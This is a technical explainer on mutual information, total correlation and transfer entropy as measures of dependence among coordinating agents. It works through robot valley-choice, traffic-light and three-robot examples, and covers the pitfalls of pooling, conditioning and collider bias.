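# Mutual information and total correlation as measures of dependence between two or more agents

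## Mutual information, total correlation and why they agree for two agents

Mutual information and total correlation are quantities from information theory. Mutual information measures how strongly two random variables depend on each other, and total correlation extends this to any number of variables. Researchers who work on multi-agent systems, such as teams of robots or learning programs, use both to express in one number how strongly the agents' behaviours depend on each other. For two agents, the two measures are equal.

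*Planning Not to Talk* (Karabag, Neary and Topcu, 2022) describes two robots that must reach separate targets across rough terrain while keeping a minimum distance from each other. Only two narrow valleys lead through the terrain. In the paper, the robots may share a valley if they take turns, but suppose for simplicity that they must take different valleys. An observer who has watched many runs sees the first robot enter the top valley. How much has the observer learned about the second robot's route?

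How much an observer learns about one robot by seeing the other depends on how the pair chooses. If both robots act on a single toss of a fair coin, with heads for one arrangement and tails for the other, an observer who sees one robot knows where the other is. If each robot tosses its own coin, the observer learns nothing about the other robot, and half the time the robots end up in the same valley. The observer also learns nothing if the first robot always takes the top valley and the second always takes the bottom one, because both positions were already certain.

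### Agents, policies and trajectories

An agent here is anything that repeatedly picks an action in some state. Karabag and colleagues model each agent as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a starting state, a set of actions, and the probability of each next state after each action. Their robots move on a grid, where each state is a cell and the actions are to move one step in any of four directions or stay in place. A joint state lists the states of all the agents, and a joint action lists one action for each of them. A joint policy gives the probability of every joint action in every joint state. A trajectory is the resulting sequence of states and actions over one episode (s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂ and so on).

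A joint policy can make the agents' choices depend on each other. For example, the first robot can take the top valley and the second the bottom with probability ½, and the reverse with probability ½, although neither robot can carry out its half alone. Under decentralised policies, each agent chooses using only its own observations and independent randomness, so in any one situation the probability of a joint action is the product of the agents' separate probabilities. If each robot picks a valley by flipping a fair coin, each of the four combinations has probability ½ × ½ = ¼, and the robots collide in two of them.

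*Decentralized Master-Mind* (2026), a paper on finding paths for many agents at once, analyses a similar case, in which an expert planner resolves an ambiguous situation in one of two coordinated ways with equal probability. Separate policies cannot reproduce that pattern, even with unlimited capacity. The agents' joint policy can differ from a product of separate policies only if their messages include the results of their random choices, so that each agent can take its neighbours' draws into account before choosing an action.

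### Entropy and Kullback–Leibler divergence

Both measures rest on entropy, the average uncertainty of a random variable. For a variable X that takes the value x with probability p(x), the entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x).

Entropy is the average of −log p(x), which is large for rare outcomes and small for common ones. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, a word that the statistician John Tukey suggested and Claude Shannon adopted in 1948. A robot that picks its valley with a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A robot that takes the top valley 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits, and one that always takes the same valley has an entropy of zero. Natural logarithms give entropy in nats. One bit is 0.693 nats, so figures from different papers are comparable only when they are in the same unit.

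The same formula applied to pairs of outcomes gives the joint entropy H(X,Y). Two robots with separate fair coins have four equally likely combinations and a joint entropy of 2 bits, while two robots that share one coin have two combinations and a joint entropy of 1 bit. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty that remains about Y once an observer knows X. It equals H(X,Y) − H(X), which is 1 bit for the robots with separate coins and zero for the robots that share one.

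The other ingredient is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)].

*Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024), a primer on information measures for group behaviour, explains the KL divergence as the information lost when someone assumes Q in place of the actual distribution P. If the robot uses the top valley 90% of the time and an observer believes it uses each valley equally often, the divergence is 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.763 − 0.232 = 0.531 bits. If instead the robot uses the valleys equally often and the observer expects a 90% preference, the divergence is 0.737 bits. The order of the two distributions matters, so the KL divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the distributions are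 equal.

### Mutual information

Let X be the first robot's valley and Y the second's. If the robots were independent, the probability of each pair of valleys would be p(x)p(y), the product of the separate probabilities. Mutual information is the KL divergence between the actual joint distribution and this product:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log [p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))].

It also has a form in entropies alone:

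I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y).

Since H(X,Y) − H(X) is the conditional entropy H(Y|X), a third way to write the mutual information is H(Y) − H(Y|X). This is how much seeing the first robot's choice reduces the observer's uncertainty about the second's. Mutual information stays the same when X and Y are swapped, so seeing the second robot's choice reduces the uncertainty about the first's by the same amount.

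The table shows this calculation for four ways of choosing. The first four columns of numbers give the probability of each combination, with the first robot's valley named first. The remaining columns are in bits.

| How the robots choose | Top, bottom | Bottom, top | Both top | Both bottom | H(X) | H(Y) | H(X,Y) | I(X;Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared fair coin, always different | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
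| Different in 90% of runs | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 1.469 | 0.531 |
| A separate fair coin each | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Fixed assignment | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the robots that always differ, the KL form has two nonzero terms, each equal to 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.25) = 0.5, so the total is 1 bit. This is the maximum for two fair choices, because mutual information never exceeds the smaller of the two entropies.

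In the second row, a fault puts both robots in the same valley once in ten runs, equally often at the top and at the bottom. Each robot still uses each valley half the time, so an observer who watched only one of them would notice no change. The KL form gives 2 × 0.45 log₂(0.45/0.25) + 2 × 0.05 log₂(0.05/0.25) = 0.763 − 0.232 = 0.531 bits. One failure in ten thus removes nearly half of the mutual information, because an observer who has seen the first robot still has 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the second, which is in the other valley with probability 0.9 and in the same one with probability 0.1.

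The mutual information is 0.531 bits, the same as the figure above for the observer who wrongly expected an even-handed robot, because mutual information is an average of KL divergences. *Measures of correlation and mixtures of product measures* (Austin, 2018) gives this identity. For each value of X, one computes the KL divergence of the distribution of Y given that value from the ordinary distribution of Y, and then averages the results. Seeing the first robot in either valley changes the odds on the second from 50–50 to 90–10. The KL divergence is 0.531 bits in both cases, so the average is too.

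The fixed assignment in the last row is the best way to do the task, but it has zero mutual information. The robots never meet, and because neither robot's choice varies, knowing one choice gives no information about the other. If a shared coin flip sent both robots to the *same* valley on each run, they would fail every time, yet their mutual information would be one bit. Mutual information measures how strongly the choices depend on each other, so it doesn't show whether that dependence helps with the task.

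Another identity in Austin's paper connects the measure to decentralised policies. Suppose someone replaces the joint distribution p(x,y) with a pair of independent choices, q(x) for the first robot and r(y) for the second. The KL divergence from the original to the replacement is then

I(X;Y) + D(p(x)‖q(x)) + D(p(y)‖r(y)).

The last two terms are zero when each robot keeps the frequencies it had before. No independent pair can come closer than that, and the remaining divergence is the mutual information. For the robots with a shared coin, the closest independent substitute gives each robot its own fair coin, at a divergence of 1 bit. If the first robot instead favours the top valley and the second the bottom, both with probability 0.9, the divergence rises to 1 + 0.737 + 0.737 = 2.474 bits. Yet these robots take different valleys in 82% of runs, against 50% for the robots with separate fair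 coins. The divergence measures how closely independent agents copy a joint pattern of behaviour, and a worse copy can do the job better. *Decentralized Master-Mind* likewise uses its own bound only as a limit on how well separately acting agents can match an expert's joint distribution.

### Total correlation and the two-agent identity

The KL form of mutual information extends to a larger team without any new idea. For n variables X₁ to Xₙ, one per agent, total correlation is the KL divergence between their joint distribution and the product of their separate distributions:

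C(X₁;…;Xₙ) = Σ p(x₁,…,xₙ) log [p(x₁,…,xₙ) / (p(x₁) × … × p(xₙ))].

*Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2025), for example, applies this definition to the successive states and actions of a single agent. Like mutual information, total correlation is never negative, and it is zero only when all the variables are independent.

The entropy form follows in a few lines. The logarithm of a quotient is a difference of logarithms, so the sum splits into two parts:

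C = Σ p(x₁,…,xₙ) log p(x₁,…,xₙ) − Σ p(x₁,…,xₙ) log [p(x₁) × … × p(xₙ)].

By the definition of entropy, the part before the minus sign is −H(X₁,…,Xₙ). In the other part the logarithm of a product becomes a sum of logarithms, one for each agent. Consider the piece for the first agent, Σ p(x₁,…,xₙ) log p(x₁). The logarithm depends only on x₁, so one can add up the joint probabilities over everything the other agents might do, which leaves p(x₁). The piece shrinks to Σ p(x₁) log p(x₁), or −H(X₁), and the minus sign in front turns it into +H(X₁). The same happens for every other agent, and the result is

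C(X₁;…;Xₙ) = H(X₁) + … + H(Xₙ) − H(X₁,…,Xₙ).

Total correlation is therefore the sum of the separate entropies minus the joint entropy. For n = 2, with X and Y in place of X₁ and X₂, this is H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y), which is the mutual information. The KL forms also agree, since the product in the denominator has only the factors p(x) and p(y). The 1 bit and the 0.531 bits in the table are thus also the total correlations of the two pairs of robots. The *Total Correlation* page in the documentation of dit, a Python library for information measures, shows the expected 1.0 for two fair bits that always agree.

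Austin notes this standard identity for the KL form, and *Deep Deterministic Nonlinear ICA via Total Correlation Minimization with Matrix-Based Entropy Functional* (2026), a paper on separating mixed signals, gives it in a single line after the two entropy formulas. The identity also follows from building up a team one agent at a time. According to *Multivariate information measures* (2011), total correlation equals I(X₁;X₂), plus the mutual information between the first two agents taken together and the third, and so on until the team is complete. With two agents, only the first term remains. A third agent adds a term that the pairs alone do not determine, and the choice of measure then matters because several valid extensions of mutual information exist for three or more variables, as Varley (2026) points out in *The many faces of multivariate information*.

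### What the number means as a saving

Entropy can be understood as the length of a description. With the best possible code, a long record of a variable X takes H(X) bits per entry on average. You and colleagues use this to interpret total correlation as the amount of information, which they measure in nats, that a sender saves by encoding all the variables together instead of independently.

Suppose an engineer wants to store which valleys the two robots took in 1,000 runs. One file per robot takes 1,000 bits each. If the robots always take different valleys, the engineer can replace the second file with a note that the second robot took the other valley. The record shrinks from 2,000 bits to 1,000, which is 1 bit less per run.

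For the robots that differ 90% of the time, the engineer can keep the first file and add a list of the exceptions. The list will contain about 100 of the 1,000 runs, and an efficient code can store it in roughly 469 bits. The whole record then takes about 1,469 bits, which saves 531 bits, or 0.531 per run. This figure is an average that a long record approaches. In nats, the saving per run is 0.693 for the robots that always differ and 0.368 for those that differ 90% of the time. The saving is zero for robots with separate coins, and also for the fixed assignment, because its record needs no bits.

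### The names

Shannon defined and analysed the two-variable quantity in 1948, and Robert Fano later named it mutual information. Satosi Watanabe introduced total correlation under that name in 1960, in an *IBM Journal of Research and Development* article on analysing multivariate correlation. According to *Quantifying and Visualizing Attribute Interactions*, McGill had described the same concept in 1954 without naming it. Varley adds that Tononi, Sporns and Edelman derived it independently in work on brain complexity published in 1994.

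The most common alternative name for total correlation is multi-information. *Quantifying and Visualizing Attribute Interactions* credits the name to Studeny and Vejnarova (1998), in *The multiinformation function as a tool for measuring stochastic dependence*, but it already appears in the title of Studený (1987), *Asymptotic behaviour of empirical multiinformation*. That paper traces the concept to earlier work by Perez, who called it "dependence tightness". Other authors call it "integration" or "spatial stochastic interaction".

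"Multivariate mutual information" is the term most likely to confuse readers, because it has two meanings. The 2026 paper on signal separation gives it as another name for total correlation, while *Anatomy of a Bit* (2011) uses it only for a different quantity, the information shared by all the variables at once. *Anatomy of a Bit* also avoids "multi-information" because the term is ambiguous. For two agents, both quantities equal ordinary mutual information, so the confusion does no harm.

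### From single choices to trajectories

The derivation holds for any X and Y that have a probability distribution, so each can be a single choice or everything a robot does during an episode. Karabag and colleagues use total correlation to study how a team copes when communication fails. Their variable for each agent is its whole path of states and actions under the joint policy, and the total correlation is the sum of the entropies of the agents' paths minus the entropy of the joint path. They note that for two agents, this equals the mutual information between the agents' state-action processes.

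The mutual information between trajectories depends on how often the agents make a new shared random choice. Suppose the robots meet three forks in a row and must take different branches at each. If they toss a new shared coin at every fork, their trajectories have 3 bits of mutual information. If they toss one coin at the start to decide which robot goes left at all three forks, their trajectories have 1 bit, although the robots are equally well coordinated in both cases.

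An endless series of fresh coin tosses would make the total infinite. The entropy form is then undefined, because it subtracts one infinite quantity from another, but the KL form is still defined. Austin extends both measures to such variables by sorting each variable's outcomes into finitely many classes, calculating the measure for those classes, and taking the supremum over all ways of sorting. The two measures remain equal for two agents, though both may be infinite. In practice, researchers keep the quantities finite. You et al. formulate their problem over a fixed number of time steps, and Karabag et al., when they compute policies, add an end state that the team enters once it has succeeded or can no longer succeed.

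## Choosing which behaviour to measure

Mutual information and total correlation describe random variables, so a researcher has to choose which variables represent the agents. Two researchers who choose different variables can apply the same formula to the same pair of robots and get 1 bit and 0 bits, and both can be right. The usual choices are the actions pooled over a whole record, the actions given the joint state, the actions given what each agent observes, and whole trajectories.

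The table gives the question behind each choice and the score in bits for three pairs of robots that make one decision per episode. The first pair obeys a traffic light that both robots see and that counts as part of the joint state S. The second pair tosses a shared coin and nobody records the result. The third pair has a fixed assignment of valleys. A₁ and A₂ are the actions, and O₁ and O₂ are the observations.

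| Variables | Question | Same light | Shared coin | Fixed assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled actions, I(A₁;A₂) | How well can an outsider predict one robot from the other? | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Actions given the joint state, I(A₁;A₂\|S) | Do the robots match their random choices beyond what the situation settles? | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Actions given the observations, I(A₁;A₂\|O₁,O₂) | Does anything link the choices beyond what the robots see? | 0 | 1 | 0 |
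| Whole trajectories | How far do the episodes depend on each other, by any route? | 1 | 1 | 0 |

### Pooled actions and common causes

The simplest method is to count how often each pair of actions occurs at the same step across the whole record, then compute the mutual information from those frequencies.

Suppose two robots wait at separate crossings under the same light, which is red or green with probability ½. Each robot goes on green and waits on red, and neither detects the other. Both go half the time and both wait half the time. Each robot's behaviour has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does their joint behaviour, so the mutual information is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. An outsider who sees one robot go can be certain that the other is going, but this is not evidence of coordination, because both robots are responding to the light. In the green steps alone, both robots always go, so the entropies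 and the mutual information are zero. The same holds for the red steps, so the average mutual information given the light is zero.

The effect is the same but smaller if each robot independently disobeys the light 10% of the time. The two robots then act alike in 82% of steps, and their pooled actions have 0.320 bits of mutual information, although the mutual information given the light is still zero.

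Common causes are often hard to spot. *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (2026), which computes mutual information between the internal representations of pairs of agents, warns that a high value can come from direct interaction, indirect coupling, common input or shared labels. The training run can also be a common cause. If a pair of robots learns one fixed assignment of valleys in half of its training runs and the reverse in the others, the mutual information is zero for each trained pair but 1 bit when the runs are pooled.

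Pooling can also hide dependence. Suppose the robots toss a shared coin at each of two junctions to decide which branches to take. They must take the same branch at the first junction and different branches at the second. The mutual information between their choices is 1 bit at each junction. If they visit both junctions equally often, all four combinations of branches are equally common in the pooled record, and the mutual information is zero. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019) makes this objection to instantaneous coordination, which is the mutual information between one agent's message and the other's action, averaged over episodes. This measure detects only messages that change the other agent's action regardless of context.

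### Actions given the joint state

Conditional total correlation deals with both problems. The researcher sorts the record by joint state, computes the total correlation of the actions within each state, and averages the results in proportion to how often each state occurs:

C(A₁;…;Aₙ|S) = Σ p(s) Σ p(a₁,…,aₙ|s) log [p(a₁,…,aₙ|s) / (p(a₁|s) × … × p(aₙ|s))].

In entropies, this is H(A₁|S) + … + H(Aₙ|S) − H(A₁,…,Aₙ|S). For two agents it equals the conditional mutual information I(A₁;A₂|S).

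Decentralised policies score zero in every joint state if the state determines what each agent observes. The probability of a joint action then equals the product of the agents' separate probabilities, so the ratio of the two is 1 and its logarithm is zero. Zolfimoselo, Geroliminis and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Trajectory Rewards*, define a joint policy as such a product, given the joint state and the history.

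Zero mutual information is a problem for anyone who wants to reward agents for matching their simultaneous actions. *A Variational Approach to Mutual Information-Based Coordination for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) avoids it by feeding the same random variable Z to every agent's policy, like a shared coin flip. The actions can then have positive mutual information given the state alone, though they are still independent given both the state and Z if the agents share no other randomness.

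A positive score for agents that act separately therefore indicates that the conditioning variable omits something they both used. Often this is something they remember. If two robots act on a beacon flash they saw one step ago, the current joint state may not record the flash, and the score is then 1 bit. Conditioning on the history as well returns the score to zero.

Messages have the same effect, as an experiment in *Decentralized Master-Mind* illustrates. Two agents meet in a narrow corridor, where one must go while the other waits. Three learned methods that draw each agent's action separately produced a valid pair of actions about half the time. The paper's own method, in which the agents exchange and revise tentative choices before acting, produced a valid pair 94.8% of the time after four rounds of revision and 99.9% after twelve. If the two valid outcomes are equally common, and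 so are the two invalid ones, the mutual information between the actions given the situation in the corridor is 0, 0.705 and 0.989 bits respectively. Given the messages as well, it is zero in all three cases, because even under the new method each agent draws its final action separately.

### Selected episodes

Conditioning on a common cause removes dependence that comes from that cause rather than from the agents' interaction. However, independent choices can become dependent if we condition on a consequence they share.

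The robots that choose valleys with a separate fair coin each have zero mutual information. If a researcher studies only the successful episodes, in which the robots took different valleys, two of the four combinations remain, each with probability ½, and the mutual information is 1 bit. The failed episodes alone would also give 1 bit, because in those the robots always chose the same valley. Averaging over successes and failures, as one averages over joint states, therefore still gives 1 bit instead of zero.

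Filtering out fewer failed episodes distorts the score less. If crashes destroy the logs of half the failed episodes, two thirds of the remaining logs show different valleys, and the score is 0.082 bits.

Statisticians call a common effect of two variables a collider. Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn (2016), in *The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables*, note that the false association also appears when someone conditions on an effect of the collider, for example by sorting the episodes by the repair costs that followed. It is safe to condition on a variable that was already fixed when the agents chose.

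### Actions given each agent's own observation

Agents rarely see the whole joint state, and then a joint pattern of behaviour can be out of their reach for two different reasons. *Decentralized Master-Mind* separates them. Let Oᵢ be everything agent i knows when it acts, O₋ᵢ what its teammates know, and O all of this together. For a given joint pattern of actions, the smallest average KL divergence that separately acting agents can achieve is

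C(A₁;…;Aₙ|O) + Σ I(Aᵢ;O₋ᵢ|Oᵢ).

The conditional total correlation measures the random choices that the agents would have to make together. The sum measures the information that an agent needs but only its teammates have.

In the traffic light example, suppose a planner that sees everything makes both robots obey the light, but a wall blocks the second robot's view. The light determines both actions, so the total correlation term is zero. The second robot's action still depends on 1 bit that only the first robot has, so the smallest divergence is 1 bit. A radio message with the colour of the light would reduce the divergence to zero. If the planner instead assigns valleys by a coin toss, the bit is in the total correlation term, and the message has to include the result of the toss.

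*Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026) measured I(A₁;A₂|O₁,O₂) for trained agents in 37 test scenarios, conditioning only on the current observations. It compared each estimate with the average after shuffling each agent's actions within an episode. The original estimate was higher in 24 scenarios, including all five layouts of the first version of Overcooked, a cooking game, but none of the three scenarios from a newer set of combat tasks.

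Tessera and colleagues take a positive value as consistent with conventions such as heading for different landmarks. But their agents draw their actions separately, so the exact value must be zero for agents that react only to the current observation. A value truly above zero can only come from agents with memory, whose choices can reflect their shared past. An estimate slightly above the shuffled average may be noise, and Tessera and colleagues advise caution with borderline cases.

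### Whole trajectories

When Karabag and colleagues take each agent's whole path as its variable, they identify two sources of total correlation. One is joint randomisation, as with the shared coin. The other is that an agent's actions may depend on where its teammates are, which can add to the total correlation even if the joint policy is deterministic.

The robots in their experiment slip with probability 0.05 on each move. In a simplified version, only the first robot can slip, and only once, at the mouth of a valley that both must use. The second robot watches, and if the first slips, it waits one step longer. Each robot has exactly one action in every joint state, so the conditional total correlation is zero. Yet the second robot's wait reveals that the first one slipped, so their trajectories share the full entropy of the slip, 0.286 bits.

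A researcher who wants to know whether the team relies on communication needs the trajectory score here. The robots never have to agree on a random choice, but the second robot must learn where the first is.

### Why a fixed convention scores zero

The fixed assignment of valleys scores zero in every row of the table. Any deterministic convention gives one joint action probability 1 in each joint state. Each agent's part of that action also has probability 1, so the score is the logarithm of 1/1, which is zero. The pair with the shared coin is just as well coordinated but scores 1 bit.

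One pair follows a convention that a designer or a training process fixed before the episode began, while the other coordinates using a coin flip during the episode. Conditional total correlation measures only agreement on random choices made during the episode. The trajectory measure also captures reactions to teammates, but it still misses agreement that was fully settled beforehand.

This isn't rare, because conventions are often the best a team can do. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011) proves that every decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of a team whose members see only part of the situation, has at least one optimal joint policy that is deterministic. A random policy amounts to a mixture of deterministic ones, so its expected reward is an average of theirs and can't exceed the best of them. Zolfimoselo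 and colleagues likewise show that in their model, restricting the team to separate draws does not lower the best achievable reward. In a three-robot experiment described in the section on communication failure, an optimisation program arrives at such a convention without anyone prescribing it.

*Action-Graph Policies* (2026) describes a task that pays a reward only if exactly one agent acts. Independent agents can earn this reward every time if the first always acts and the others never do. The paper also proves that every set of independent policies stays a positive KL divergence away from a chosen optimal joint policy, which is consistent with this because the chosen policy must be one that randomises.

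A low score is therefore not evidence that a team is uncoordinated, as Tessera and colleagues also caution. Pairing robots from different training runs reveals more. If half the runs produce one assignment of valleys and half the reverse, a first robot from one run and a second robot from another will choose the same valley about half the time.

### Dependence and influence

Mutual information is symmetric, so it can't show which agent affects which. A common first step is to measure the time-lagged mutual information I(X₍ₜ₋₁₎;Yₜ) between one agent's behaviour at the previous time step and the other's at the present one. Schreiber, in *Measuring Information Transfer*, objects that this still doesn't separate information the agents exchange from information they share because of a common history or input.

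Two robots that shuttle between the ends of a corridor, always at opposite ends, show the problem. Over many steps, their lagged mutual information is 1 bit in both directions, even if each robot just follows its own clock. Schreiber's remedy is transfer entropy, which conditions on the receiving agent's own past:

T(X→Y) = I(Yₜ; past of X | past of Y).

Transfer entropy measures how much the first agent's past improves a prediction of the second agent's next step, beyond what the second agent's own past provides. It is zero for the shuttling robots, because each robot's last position already determines its next one. If instead the first robot picks each move by coin toss and the second copies it one step later, the transfer entropy is 1 bit from the first to the second and zero in the other direction.

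The chain rule for mutual information connects this to whole trajectories. Write X₍<ₜ₎ for everything the first agent did before step t. For two agents,

I(X;Y) = Σₜ [ I(X₍<ₜ₎;Yₜ|Y₍<ₜ₎) + I(Y₍<ₜ₎;Xₜ|X₍<ₜ₎) + I(Xₜ;Yₜ|X₍<ₜ₎,Y₍<ₜ₎) ].

Each step contributes a transfer entropy in each direction, plus the dependence within the step given the joint past. The 0.286 bits from the slipping robot are transfer entropy, and the 1 bit from a shared coin at a single fork is dependence within a step. Tessera and colleagues averaged directed terms of this kind over an episode and found values above the shuffled average in 30 of the 37 scenarios. In ten of those 30, the same-step measure was not above its shuffled average.

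Transfer entropy is weak evidence of cause and effect, despite its name. Suppose the traffic light changes at random at every step, and the second robot has a slow camera that makes it react one step late. The first robot's last move then predicts the second robot's next move perfectly, so the transfer entropy is 1 bit, although neither robot influences the other. Conditioning on the light reduces the transfer entropy to zero, but this requires a record of the light. Schreiber found more transfer from a sleeping patient's heart rate to their breathing than in the reverse direction, but conceded that both might respond to a common external trigger.

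Transfer entropy can also be zero when one agent does affect another. Suppose the first robot reaches a junction at step 5 in every episode, and the second always waits for it. Nothing varies between episodes, so the transfer entropy is zero, but delaying the first robot would change what the second one does. Lizier and Prokopenko (2008), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, found a similar mismatch in a cellular automaton, a row of cells that update according to their own state and their neighbours'. In regions with a repeating pattern, transfer entropy was close to zero, while a measure based on imposing values on the neighbours showed strong effects. Averaged over the whole automaton, transfer entropy was 0.080 bits and the causal measure was 0.523 bits.

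Measuring each agent's influence separately can also miss it. James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015), in *Information Flows?*, give an example that can be restated with three robots. Two of them each flip their own fair coin to decide whether to go or wait, and the third goes only if those two did different things at the previous step. The transfer entropy from either of the first two to the third is zero, though changing either one's move would change the third's. Conditioning on the other coin-flipping robot raises the transfer entropy to 1 bit, which belongs to the two jointly. *Modes of Information Flow* (2018) makes the general point that lagged mutual information combines direct dependence with shared dependence, while transfer entropy combines direct dependence with synergy, which appears only when one observes several variables together.

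Records from agents that are still learning can also show dependence where there is none. Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026), in *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested transfer entropy on pairs of learners from separate runs, which could not have influenced each other. The test should have given false positives in about 5% of pairs, but it gave them in 100% of pairs in one game and 99.95% in the other. All the learners explored less as training went on, so training time acted as a common cause. The usual comparison with a fully shuffled record could not account for this trend because shuffling removed it.

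Discarding the early part of training cut the false alarm rate to 3.05% in the first game but only to 11.8% in the second. Shuffling within short blocks of training time, which preserves the trend, gave rates of 5.25% and 5.50%. Neither remedy was enough in a version of the first game with four learners, where the rates were 8.20% and 9.80%.

To establish influence, a researcher has to intervene by setting one agent's action from outside, then see whether the other's behaviour changes. *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Du, Ye and colleagues, 2023) does this in simulation and computes the conditional mutual information between the imposed action and the other agent's next state. It conditions on the situation because a robot directly in another's path can affect it strongly, while a distant one may not affect it at all. The influence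 reward of Jaques and colleagues, which a later section covers, also relies on estimating what would have happened under a different action.

### Fixing the variables

These steps settle the variables before any calculation:

1. Write the question as one sentence. An outsider's prediction calls for pooled actions, and agreement on random choices calls for actions given the joint state. Reliance on communication calls for trajectories, and a claim about influence calls for an intervention.
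2. Define one variable per agent, with the step or episode at which it starts and ends.
3. List everything that several agents could have responded to, including signals, messages, remembered events, random seeds, the training run and training time. Condition on the items that the question treats as background.
4. Remove any condition or filter that the agents' choices could have affected, and keep the failed episodes.
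5. Work out by hand the score for separate coins, a shared coin, a common signal and a fixed assignment. If two cases that the question must distinguish get the same score, change the variables or report a second figure, such as the success rate, beside the first.

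## Measuring dependence among three or more agents

Once a researcher has chosen one variable for each agent, mutual information measures the dependence between two agents as a single number. The researcher can extend this measure to a larger team by computing the total correlation of the whole team, adding up the mutual information of every pair, or taking the mutual information between one agent and all the others together. These three calculations give the same number for two agents, but when comparing teams of three, they can differ on which team is more dependent.

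### The chain rule

Total correlation is the sum of the separate entropies minus the joint entropy. For three agents, adding and subtracting the joint entropy of agents 1 and 2 splits it into two mutual informations:

C(X₁;X₂;X₃) = [H(X₁) + H(X₂) − H(X₁,X₂)] + [H(X₁,X₂) + H(X₃) − H(X₁,X₂,X₃)]

= I(X₁;X₂) + I(X₁,X₂;X₃).

The term I(X₁,X₂;X₃) treats agents 1 and 2 as a single variable whose values are pairs of actions. The same step works for a fourth agent, a fifth and so on. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying high-order interdependencies via multivariate extensions of the mutual information*, give the general rule:

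C(X₁;…;Xₙ) = I(X₁;X₂) + I(X₁,X₂;X₃) + … + I(X₁,…,Xₙ₋₁;Xₙ).

If an observer looks at the agents one at a time, each term is the number of bits by which the agents already seen reduce the observer's uncertainty about the next one. It is also how much smaller the next agent's file can be for someone who already has the earlier files. The rule holds for any choice of variables, and also given the joint state if every term is conditional on that state.

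The total is the same in any order, but the terms can change. Suppose robots 1 and 2 always match and robot 3 acts independently. In the order 1, 2, 3, robot 2 adds 1 bit and robot 3 adds nothing. In the order 2, 3, 1, robot 1 adds the bit. A term therefore describes an agent's relation to those before it, not that agent's own share of the dependence. Averaging over all orders removes the effect of order. *The More, the Merrier* (Koutoupis, Zervou and colleagues, 2025) does this for three variables so that none is treated specially. In the example, averaging gives robots 1 and 2 half a bit each and robot 3 zero.

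### Four teams of three robots

The following teams each make one decision per run, and every robot either goes or waits.

- **Copies.** All three robots follow one shared fair coin, so they all go or all wait.
- **Parity.** Robots 1 and 2 toss separate fair coins. Robot 3 goes if exactly one of them goes, and otherwise waits. Logicians call this rule exclusive or, or XOR.
- **One goes first.** A dispatcher picks one of the three robots at random, each with probability ⅓. That robot goes and the others wait.
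- **Matched pair.** Robots 1 and 2 follow one shared fair coin, and robot 3 tosses its own.

The table gives the entropies and both measures in bits.

| Team | Separate entropies | Joint entropy | Total correlation | Mutual information of pairs 1–2, 1–3, 2–3 | Sum over pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 1 | 3 − 1 = 2 | 1 + 1 + 1 | 3 |
| Parity | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 2 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 0 + 0 + 0 | 0 |
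| One goes first | 3 × 0.918 = 2.755 | 1.585 | 2.755 − 1.585 = 1.170 | 3 × 0.2516 | 0.755 |
| Matched pair | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 2 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 1 + 0 + 0 | 1 |

The joint entropy is 1 bit for the copies, because one coin determines everything, and 2 bits for parity and the matched pair, because each uses two coins. When one robot goes first, each robot goes with probability ⅓, so its entropy is ⅓ × 1.585 + ⅔ × 0.585 = 0.918 bits. The team has three equally likely outcomes, so its joint entropy is log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits. Any two of its robots also have three equally likely outcomes (one goes, the other goes, or neither does), so their mutual information is 2 × 0.918 − 1.585 = 0.252 bits.

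The chain rule gives the same totals: 1 + 1 for the copies, 0 + 1 for parity, 0.252 + 0.918 when one robot goes first, and 1 + 0 for the matched pair.

### Why pairwise sums overcount

If robots 1 and 2 always match, and robots 2 and 3 always match, then robots 1 and 3 must match too, but the pairwise sum still adds a full bit for robots 1 and 3. The chain rule adds only 1 bit for robot 3, because its action has 1 bit of entropy and robots 1 and 2 together can't reduce that by more than either does alone. The gap between the pairwise sum and the total correlation grows quickly with the size of the team. Ten robots that follow one coin have a total correlation of 9 bits, but a pairwise sum of 45 bits, one for each of their 45 pairs.

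The overcounting comes from loops, such as the one from robot 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1. *Exact minimax entropy models of large-scale neuronal activity* (2024) shows that the mutual informations of linked pairs add up to the total correlation when the links form a tree, a network without loops. Suppose robot 2 copies robot 1 in 90% of runs, and robot 3 copies robot 2 in 90% of runs, with independent errors. Once an observer has seen robot 2, also seeing robot 1 doesn't help predict robot 3, so I(X₁,X₂;X₃) equals I(X₂;X₃). The total correlation is therefore 0.531 + 0.531 = 1.062 bits. Robots 1 and 3 also act alike in 82% of runs because both resemble robot 2. Adding the 0.320 bits of mutual information between them raises the pairwise sum to 1.382 bits.

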